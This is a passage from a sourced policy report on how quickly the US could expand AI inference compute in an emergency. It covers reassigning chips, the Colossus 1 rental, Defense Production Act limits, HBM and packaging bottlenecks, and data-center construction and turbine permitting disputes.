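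Some steps toward that total are much harder than others. The table below uses the higher count of 16 million and lab estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development (R&D), so the last column compares each total with the half of OpenAI's compute that served users. The US row assumes the country had 72% of the chips, the share of global compute that has gone there since 2022 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

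| Chips running OpenAI's model | H100-equivalents (millions) | Multiple of OpenAI's serving capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Those already serving its users | 0.9 | 1 |
| All of OpenAI's | 1.7 | 2 |
| Also those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI | 6.1 | 7 |
| All chips in the United States | 11.5 | 13 |
| All chips in the world | 16 | 18 |

OpenAI's chief executive could order the first doubling of inference compute by stopping research and training, without any new law, contract or data center. That would delay the next model, a serious drawback if the emergency is a race against another developer. It would also stop some of the research that makes models cheaper to run. Doing so might well be worthwhile for a crisis lasting a few weeks.

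Taking chips from the other labs would shut down or slow services that people already rely on. A hospital that uses Claude gains nothing if the government moves Claude's chips to a new OpenAI model and the hospital has to start again with that model. The remaining chips do less visible work. Some run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, while others generate images, support biology research or choose what people see on Instagram. Pausing ad recommendations for a week would do the public little harm but cost Meta a lot of money.

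Most foreign chips are unavailable. About 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, and in a race China would be using it for its own models. Another 18% or so is in other countries, whose governments might want it for the same crisis. American companies own some of the data centers in those countries and could agree to help, but the local governments could still object.

A model tuned for Nvidia chips needs new low-level software before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and engineers then have to check that its answers haven't changed. A developer that already uses all three, as Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes, could use reassigned chips much sooner. Chip age also matters, especially for agents. Nvidia's Blackwell systems supported many more coding agents per megawatt than its previous generation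 in a June 2026 benchmark listed in Artificial Analysis' *All articles*, so reassigning a million H100-equivalents of old chips would provide less capacity for agents than reassigning a million of new ones.

Every additional data center also needs a copy of the model's weights, the files containing its trained parameters. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Large cloud companies already host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their customers, so they are the obvious first choice. Some recent Nvidia chips can keep weights encrypted except while using them, which helps protect against a dishonest operator, but somebody still has to set this up and check it at each site. If a model can find flaws in critical software, a government might reasonably leave thousands of chips unused because it didn't trust the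 security of the data centers they were in.

Even without these obstacles, the possible gain will shrink if the leading developers keep increasing their share of compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. A developer with 40% could reach at most 2.5 times its current compute, even if it obtained all the rest.

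### Colossus 1: a transfer between rivals

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, and expected to have access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". The contract set a reduced fee for May and June while capacity ramped up, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. The full fee therefore began no more than about two months after signing. By then the agreement covered about 325,000 chips, including some at the newer Colossus 2 site.

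Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents, adding a quarter to the roughly 1.2 million it had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic raised its limits on the day of the announcement, before most of the new chips could have been running Claude. It doubled the five-hour allowance for its coding tool and stopped reducing it at peak hours for two subscription plans. For the lowest tier of business customers, it raised the limit on input to Claude Opus from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center for 220,000 GPUs*. These increases are a poor measure of how much computing power arrived, because Anthropic also credited other recent deals and a limit is only the most a customer may use. Knowing the chips were coming may have let the company release capacity it had been holding back.

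The transfer was unusually easy because xAI was getting little out of the site. Its chatbot, Grok, used only 11% of the computing power. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) attributes this to weak demand, but low utilization can also mean that chips are switched on but waiting for data. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports technical problems that fit that explanation, including an aging network, a mix of several generations of Nvidia chips, and SpaceX's delays in connecting the site to two campuses more than ten miles away. Such faults are worse for training than for answering users, because training requires thousands of chips to work in step at the pace of the slowest, while each group of chips can handle its own user requests.

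Some Grok users may have lost out. The blogger Simon Willison quoted a customer who had just moved a project to Grok 4.1 Fast when xAI gave less than two weeks' notice that it would withdraw the model. Willison asked whether the model had been running on Colossus 1, but the connection is unproven.

SpaceX's contract with Google took longer. Google signed on June 5, and its capacity was due to ramp up through September, almost four months later. The difference suggests that two months is a reasonable estimate for moving chips that are already running and compatible with the new user's software, while other transfers may take longer. Neither figure includes negotiations, which an emergency order could shorten. Such an order could also override contracts. Under Anthropic's October terms, neither side can give notice before January 2027, and leaving takes another 90 days, so SpaceX can't voluntarily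 reassign those chips before April.

### The supercomputers of 2020

Governments have little experience of reassigning computing power in an emergency. The closest American example is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced on March 22, 2020, with the Department of Energy and IBM. National laboratories, universities and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered free time on their machines for research on the virus. Scientists applied through a single website, a panel judged the proposals, and the organizers matched each approved project with a suitable computer. The consortium started with about 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and grew to about 600, contributed by more than 40 members. It supported roughly 100 projects.

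The effort moved quickly because the supercomputers were already running, their operators already shared them with outside scientists, and most applicants knew how to use them. Members decided how much computing time to give, so nobody had to seize machines.

An AI deployment would be harder, partly because a doctor using an AI model needs an answer in seconds, whereas protein simulations can wait in a queue overnight. The consortium was also small by current standards. About 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the number of chips in Colossus 1, could match its 600 petaflops on the high-precision calculations that supercomputers do. Volunteers might donate that much computing power, but they probably wouldn't donate most of a commercial fleet that rents for billions of dollars a month. The single application process and the panel may be the most useful parts of the consortium to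 copy, because a government that obtained scarce chips would still have to choose between hospitals, power companies and the army.

### Can the government order it?

The Defense Production Act may let the president take cloud capacity from providers that don't volunteer it, but lawyers could argue either side. The argument for it is that the allocation power in Title I extends to services, and that the act's definition of national defense includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's rules for Title I let officials tell a supplier to reserve capacity for priority orders, or limit how much goes to a particular use. The act also protects a supplier from damages if it breaks another contract to comply.

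Customers who lost their chips might not get compensation either. During the First World War, the government took over a steel company's output, which made a customer's valuable contract worthless. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed that customer nothing.

Opponents could argue that such an order would amount to requisition, a power Congress let lapse in 1953. Evicting one AI developer so that a competitor can serve the public goes well beyond giving priority to the government's own order for a service the company already sells. Opponents could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency used an old law to make decisions of vast economic importance. Taking control of most of the country's AI compute would probably be such a decision.

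Commerce's rules also protect some companies that use their own chips. A supplier can reject a priority order for something it produces only for itself and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept priority orders up to the amount it sold. Google rents out a large share of its chips, so it would have to accept many orders, while a company that kept all its chips for its own products might be able to refuse. Officials could try an allocation order instead, but their power to issue one is more disputed.

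The government's case is strongest when it buys computing power for its own agencies from a commercial cloud, and weakest when the computing power would go from one private developer to another. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which are less confrontational and give companies a defense against antitrust claims when they share out scarce supplies. The government used one during the pandemic to coordinate the distribution of medical equipment. Under a similar agreement, companies might pause research and lend chips long before a court could decide whether the president can force them to.

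### Using less computing power for each task

Operators can also get more work out of the chips they have. With *speculative decoding*, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can triple decoding speed but doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is about 1.6- to 2-fold, according to Epoch AI. Most large providers probably use it already, so an emergency order to adopt it would achieve little.

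Switching to a smaller model can save much more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027. With the most capable models, those chips could run roughly 33 million to 170 million agents at once, which would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran nonstop. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 57 times as many.

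For routine work, a provider can make this change in software within days by sending easy requests to the cheaper model. It can also move non-urgent work to the night, when chips would otherwise be idle. Anthropic gave its customers incentives to do this during the shortage. Neither measure requires anyone to give up chips.

A cheaper model may lack the capability that prompted the emergency, but cheaper models tend to catch up. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index in the spring of 2026 as GPT-5 had the previous August. If that pattern holds, an official could expect an affordable substitute for a new model in months rather than years, which is still too late for a rollout planned for next month. Until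 then, the official could reserve the new model for tasks that only it can do and use cheaper ones for the rest, provided someone has tested which tasks those are.

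## New AI chips: memory, packaging and factories

Once an official has reassigned every installed chip within reach, any further inference compute has to come from new chips. Nvidia, Google and others design AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, so an order for more depends on a few factories that are already busy.

### From wafer to working server

TSMC first makes the processor, or *logic die*, on a silicon wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls this form of *advanced packaging* CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

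Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to be ready when packaging starts, so its makers must begin before then. After shipment, manufacturers build the chips into servers and racks, and data center staff install and test them. When counting running chips, Epoch AI allows three to six months between purchase and use.

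Adding up these figures gives a rough minimum for a buyer who never has to queue and has HBM waiting:

| What the buyer gets first claim on | Time until the chip is running |
|---|---|
| A finished chip | 3–6 months |
| A chip about to enter packaging | 5–8 months |
| A new logic wafer | 7–10 months |

Some of the installation time is probably spent waiting for a building or power, so a site with empty, powered racks could be faster. The weeks in the factory are harder to cut, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order. A chipmaker can move a few wafers to the front of the queues between machines, but this doesn't help if every wafer is urgent. The top rating stopped helping at the Thordarson plant in 1944 for a similar reason.

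### What taking wafers from phones would achieve

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Phones and laptops use the same advanced logic wafers, so an emergency order could in principle divert wafers from those products to AI chips.

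If AI chips already use a share $s_i$ of input $i$, taking all the rest from other customers can multiply chip output by at most

$$m = \min_i \frac{1}{s_i}$$

| Input | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Largest possible multiple from diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 12% | 8.3 |
| CoWoS packaging | At least 90% | 1.1 |
| HBM | At least 90% | 1.1 |

Even if the government took every phone maker's wafers, it would get at most 11% more AI chips. The rest of the processors would stay in storage because there would not be enough memory or packaging to finish them.

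Diverting packaging and memory worldwide would raise AI chip production by 11%, a small gain compared with the growth already under way. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, production would grow by 11% in about six weeks without the diversion.

The true gain might be somewhat larger or smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity, which would let them use up to a quarter more than they do now. HBM would still limit the gain, and not all of the leftover HBM is available, because the figure for other users includes estimation errors and stacks that Chinese companies have bought.

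The binding constraint on AI chip production has already changed once. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarcer, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as its older H200.

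Logic chip production may be the next constraint. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and Epoch AI expects a more serious shortage of advanced wafers over the next few years. Diverting wafers from phones could then help more than it would have in 2025, provided memory supply has caught up.

Individual chip lines can grow much faster than the average. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Broadcom was also switching to better chips. That is nearly seven times what Anthropic got from Colossus 1. But chips take so long to produce that TSMC must have started many of these wafers a quarter earlier, and somebody must have reserved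 the memory and packaging before that. An official who gave an order in July therefore couldn't have expected the same result by September.

### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. Memory makers can therefore shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, though they need extra equipment to stack the chips and make vertical connections through them.

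Making HBM leaves less wafer capacity for other memory. HBM takes about three times as much capacity per bit as DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a post on a specialist blog. The memory in one B300 therefore uses capacity that could have made about 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

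SK Hynix has moved furthest toward HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Borecraft cites an estimate that HBM took up nearly 30% of the company's DRAM output in 2025 and will approach 40% by 2027. That is a shift of about ten percentage points in two years, even with enormous profits as an incentive. Mike Howard of the research firm TechInsights also says that converting production lines takes years, according to a talk summary published by the industry association SEMI.

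Sales figures suggest faster growth. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. But some of that increase may reflect higher prices, and the makers had planned for the growth. An order today to convert production lines would probably produce little extra HBM in the first year.

Suppose a memory maker uses 30 of every 100 wafers for HBM. To double its HBM output only by converting wafers from ordinary memory, it would need 30 of the other 70, which would cut its ordinary memory output by 43%. Much smaller shifts have already raised prices for electronics buyers. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and suppliers' inventories fell from about 17 weeks of supply to four, according to TrendForce data in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*. Major PC makers confirmed price increases of 15–20%, IntuitionLabs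 reports.

With four weeks of inventory, there is hardly any stock for a government to take. Conversion could also hinder the deployment it was meant to help, because AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM, and a hospital can't use a model without computers for its staff. Rumors of an order might add to hoarding, which CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes among everyone from street traders to large manufacturers.

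### When new memory factories will help

The largest suppliers expect the memory shortage to last for years. Samsung predicted in July 2026 that it would be worse in 2027 and persist through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030, according to an October report (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

New factories are on the way. The South Korean dates below come from Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands*, the Indiana date from IntuitionLabs, and the New York date from SoftwareSeni's *When Will the Memory Shortage End*.

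| Memory factory | Expected production |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, first Yongin plant, South Korea | February 2027 |
| Samsung, first P5 plant, South Korea | July 2027 |
| SK Hynix, second Yongin plant, South Korea | Second half of 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana (HBM) | 2028–2029, in volume |
| Samsung, second P5 plant and Yongin plant, South Korea | About 2029 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 |

After production starts, engineers still have to raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work, and increase output. MS Hwang of Counterpoint Research told Benzinga (2026) that the makers' expansions would not all be adding output until 2028 at the earliest.

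A factory ordered now would supply memory even later. CIGI estimates that building and equipping one takes two years or more, and Micron, which broke ground in New York in January 2026, expects to start production there four years later. Even if a new factory took only two years, its first output would come at the end of 2028. Packaging and installation would take another five to eight months, so the memory would reach working servers in mid-2029 at best.

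Money can't speed this up much. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Even so, the company has brought its first Yongin plant forward by only about three months. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, so a government that got SK Hynix to the front of ASML's queue would delay another chipmaker, possibly one expanding for the same emergency.

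Prepayment can remove a different delay, the time companies spend deciding whether to build. Memory makers have often expanded during a shortage and then suffered when prices collapsed. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year and return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of that payout comes from a one-off investment gain, but the company could evidently afford to build more. If fear of a glut is holding it back, guaranteed purchases might persuade it to start another factory immediately.

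Some forecasters share that fear. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors have also begun to worry about oversupply. The suppliers' gloomier forecasts deserve some suspicion, because customers who expect years of shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. Still, SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multiyear deals. Even if the optimists are right, much of the memory a government might need next spring would already be promised to other buyers.

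### Whom a US order can reach

A president could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Micron, all American companies, fill government orders first. The act gives no comparable control over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in South Korea.

This limit is a bigger obstacle to making more chips than to redirecting them. American designers already buy most of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, so an order to the designers would cover most of the finished chips. If Nvidia has a contract for SK Hynix's memory, the government could claim the chips that Nvidia builds with it. But the government couldn't make SK Hynix convert another production line to HBM or cancel a sale to a foreign phone maker. It would have to persuade or pay the company, or get help from the South Korean government.

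South Korea and Taiwan might well cooperate, but they would have their own companies to protect and perhaps their own plans for the new model. Subsidies under the Defense Production Act can't go to factories in either place.

TSMC's plants in Arizona are subject to US law. The company has announced $165 billion of investment in the United States, including a project with a $6.6 billion federal award. But eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) points out that this investment doesn't immediately replace Taiwan's role in advanced manufacturing. Wafers from Arizona still need HBM and advanced packaging, so giving an order priority at the Arizona plants wouldn't by itself produce a finished AI chip.

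### If the emergency is a war over Taiwan

A war or blockade could create an urgent need for AI and cut off new chips at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. South Korea's memory factories might keep running, but there would be nowhere to package most of their HBM.

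A halt in Taiwan's exports would take a few months to affect the amount of computing power in use. If exports had stopped at the end of 2025, companies could have spent the next three to six months installing the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents they had bought but weren't yet running. The computing power in use would have grown by 25–67% and then almost stopped growing. In the year to mid-2026, the world's computing power actually grew about 2.6-fold. At that rate, a year-long cutoff would leave the world with about 48–64% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

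A long interruption could do more harm than this suggests, because damaged factories would take years to replace. Emergency planners would then depend on the chips already installed and on any software improvements that let those chips serve more people.

A cutoff would also hurt China, which research summarized by Stewart found to be more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. In a race between the two countries, a cutoff might therefore leave the United States no further behind, but an American hospital would still have to wait for capacity.

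China could also restrict supplies without a war. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Losing even a small share of supplies can stop production if a factory has no approved substitute for a particular gas or part.

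AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for the US chip industry. It recommends mineral reserves, a wider range of suppliers, and backup suppliers that manufacturers have approved in advance. A reserve could supply a factory within days of an order, but a new supplier's materials would first have to pass the factory's tests. The government would need to pay for both while the existing suppliers were still delivering.

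## Data-center construction: the Colossus site in Memphis

New chips also need a building with enough power and cooling. The best-known case of preparing one quickly is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and which Anthropic now rents. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s had come online there after 122 days, according to Fortune (2024). Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that 16 months is typically considered very impressive for a similar project. xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it had heard an estimate of 24 months.

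### A factory, a stock of chips and rented machines

xAI started with a vacant Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial part of the city. The company inherited a roof, a floor and road access, and a 1.1-gigawatt gas power plant stood nearby, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood points out. But the factory's own grid connection was far too small. When xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025, Musk recalled that the building had 15 megawatts and the first stage needed 120.

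Musk's control of other companies also helped xAI get chips. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to X and xAI. It is unclear whether those chips went to Memphis, but few buyers can redirect another company's order.

xAI rented gas turbines on trailers to get power before the grid could supply it. The Tennessee Valley Authority later approved more than 100 megawatts for the site, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Thousands of chips training one model start and pause together, so the power they draw can change faster than a generator can follow. xAI put Tesla's Megapack batteries between the generators and the chips to smooth out these swings, R&D World reports.

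The chips are liquid-cooled, so the site also needed machines to chill the water. Musk said xAI rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. If that's right, a government using the same approach could cool only about four such sites at once.

xAI used Nvidia's Ethernet equipment for the network. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. It probably began on only part of the cluster, since Epoch AI puts the site at 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. A data center used only to answer users' requests could open even more gradually.

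xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. Epoch AI's data show 200,000 H100-equivalents on February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after Musk's announcement. Perhaps the company started counting later, or the evidence took time to appear. Either way, it was very fast.

### How much time the old factory saved

Epoch AI's method for estimating when data centers start operating gives a rough way to divide the credit. Epoch AI assumes the first chips will be running 150 days after satellite images show a finished roof. In that time, crews fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI moves the estimate later if power or cooling is delayed.

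Sixteen months is about 487 days, so xAI saved roughly 365 days. A builder who starts with an existing building saves 487 − 150 = 337 days. On these figures, about eleven of the twelve months xAI saved came from using an existing building, and about one came from working faster.

That comparison is too harsh on xAI, because a company putting up a new building can arrange power and cooling during construction, whereas xAI had to find more than 100 megawatts in four months. The 150 days also cover only the time to the first sign of operation, while xAI had 100,000 chips running in 122 days. The 15 megawatts it inherited would have run only about 12,500 of them. xAI needed both the factory and the rented machines, and an order to hurry would not have produced either.

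### Colossus 2 and its rivals

xAI did much the same again at Colossus 2, also in Memphis. It bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by August, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. Oracle, the developer Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get that far in Abilene, Texas.

The table compares Colossus 2 with Abilene and with Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic. The New Carlisle site was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The third column uses Epoch AI's estimates of when each site had 250,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. *IT power* is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling.

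| Site | Starting point | Time to 250,000–300,000 H100-equivalents | IT power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Warehouse, March 2025 | About 7 months | 946 MW |
| New Carlisle | Farmland, early 2024 | About 16 months | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene | New construction, mid-2024 | About 18 months | 824 MW |

Again the site with a ready-made building was nine to eleven months ahead. Some of that lead also came from the turbines.

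The later stages took longer than planned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which was due to reach one gigawatt in February 2026. In April, the site had only about half of its present computing power, so it was almost certainly still short of a gigawatt. By September, its IT power alone was 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore took between 13 and 18 months, still close to the fast end of the range.

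Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world in September. New Carlisle had passed it by November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but the ranking is uncertain. About one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and another version of Epoch AI's database ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts.

Meta avoided the wait for new buildings in a different way, by putting some of its chips in large tents. Its Prometheus site in Ohio grew from about 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 680,000 in May 2026. But around 40% of AI data-center projects may be running late, some of the biggest by more than three months, according to a satellite analysis described by Tom's Hardware.

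### The fight over the turbines

Part of xAI's speed came from running turbines before it had air-pollution permits for them. At Colossus 1 it used more than 30 temporary turbines under an exemption for machines that stay less than a year, Tri-State Defender reports. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. The NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit 6–1 in December.

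For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would be gone within 12 months. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines, able to generate 495 megawatts, and the NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By June there were 57 (Route Fifty, 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*).

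The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away. In a separate class action, residents complain of constant noise, lost sleep and falling property values. The 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. That figure is what the turbines are capable of emitting, not a measurement. The NAACP cites a study that estimates the health damage from the planned permanent turbines at $30–44 million a year.

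xAI's defense is that it relied on what the regulator told it. It has also argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private groups to bring such suits. When Mississippi granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, the company promised jobs, economic growth and power for American AI, the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported. The federal government took its side. In June the Justice Department argued that the data center was vital to military operations, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*, and Mississippi's governor and a senior Pentagon official also asked the court to dismiss the case.

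On October 19, 2026, the court refused to let the Justice Department end the NAACP's suit against xAI. It ruled that the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to end a citizens' suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that right. On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines aren't exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind a federal court.

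xAI did better with the state. In November a Mississippi board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The October rulings let the lawsuit continue but didn't switch anything off. The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction, which could.

For a company in a hurry, an injunction is a much bigger threat than a fine. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation every day for a year, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. Google alone pays SpaceX, xAI's parent, that much for computing power in about six weeks. A company could accept the fine in order to start eight months before its permit arrived, though paying it would not undo the neighbors' exposure to the exhaust.

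### Permits, federal land and local bans

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It mainly covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It directs federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews, speed up permits under air and water laws, and make federal land available.

Such an order can only speed up what federal agencies do, which for many data centers is very little. Amazon's project in Madison County, Mississippi, did not significantly involve any federal agency, according to MMCG Invest, and it went from a proposal before state lawmakers to groundbreaking within weeks. Workers were clearing land by spring 2024, but Epoch AI's data show the first large block of chips at the site in June 2025, so building took more than a year even though permission was almost instant.

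The permits that xAI lacked had to come from a county and a state. A president can pressure those officials, and Mississippi's needed no persuading, but relying on a friendly regulator is still risky. In the Southaven case, xAI had the support of the state and the Justice Department and still couldn't get the lawsuit dismissed. The Clean Air Act lets a governor suspend parts of a state's pollution plan for up to four months once the president has declared an energy emergency. Congress wrote that provision for situations such as homes losing heat or a surge in unemployment, so using it for a data center would invite another lawsuit.

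Federal land avoids some local obstacles, because a town usually can't apply its zoning rules there. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers that it wanted running by the end of 2027. But leasing federal land can add delay, because the lease is a federal decision and can require an environmental review that a private site would not have faced. The executive order therefore partly speeds up a step that is needed only because the land is federal.

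The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed *special compute zones*, where the government would approve data centers and their power plants together and require strong security in return. A zone approved in advance could save months in an emergency, but if it were announced only on the day of the emergency, construction would still have to start from scratch.

Away from federal land, local governments can refuse data centers. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future ones and that residents are fighting an OpenAI site in Michigan. OpenAI's Lordstown project is at a former Foxconn plant that already has a substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A crash program would look first for empty factories like that, which makes the Lordstown ban particularly awkward. In February 2026, New York legislators proposed a bill to pause permits for new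 data centers statewide for at least three years.

A president can't cancel a zoning rule or a state moratorium by executive order. Congress could override them, but it would have to pass a law and then defend it in court. These restrictions may not matter much in the first months of an emergency, since a building that needs a new permit couldn't open in time. A ban matters more if it also covers converting a factory or adding chips to a site already running.

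### Buildings and electricians

If a suitable building exists, the government can get it quickly by leasing it, or by taking it through eminent domain and arguing about the price later, provided that Congress has authorized and funded the purchase. But a warehouse with no large power line, gas pipeline or water supply nearby isn't much more useful than an empty field. Officials could prepare by keeping a list of buildings near all three and checking how much weight the floors can bear.

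Electricians are harder to find at short notice. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so an order given today would add few fully trained electricians before 2030. Governors could let electricians licensed in other states start work at once, much as states did for doctors during the pandemic, but this wouldn't increase the number of electricians nationwide. Factories could also wire power and cooling units in advance, so that less experienced people do more of the work under supervision and on-site crews only have to connect the units.

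Moving workers can be enough to staff one site. MMCG Invest puts the peak workforce on Amazon's Mississippi project at about 6,000, and a government willing to pay triple wages could probably attract that many. Ten such sites at once would need about 60,000 workers, and many would have to come from factories, power plants and data centers already under construction. Taking electricians from a building two months from opening to start a new one would leave the country with less computing power for most of the next year.

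## Electricity: the US emergency orders of 2025 and 2026

xAI filled an old factory in Memphis with chips in 122 days partly because it rented gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. A government that wanted dozens of such sites at once would soon run out of turbines to rent. It does have emergency powers over electricity, though, and the United States used them in response to more events in 2025 and 2026 than in the previous 25 years combined.

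### What section 202(c) allows

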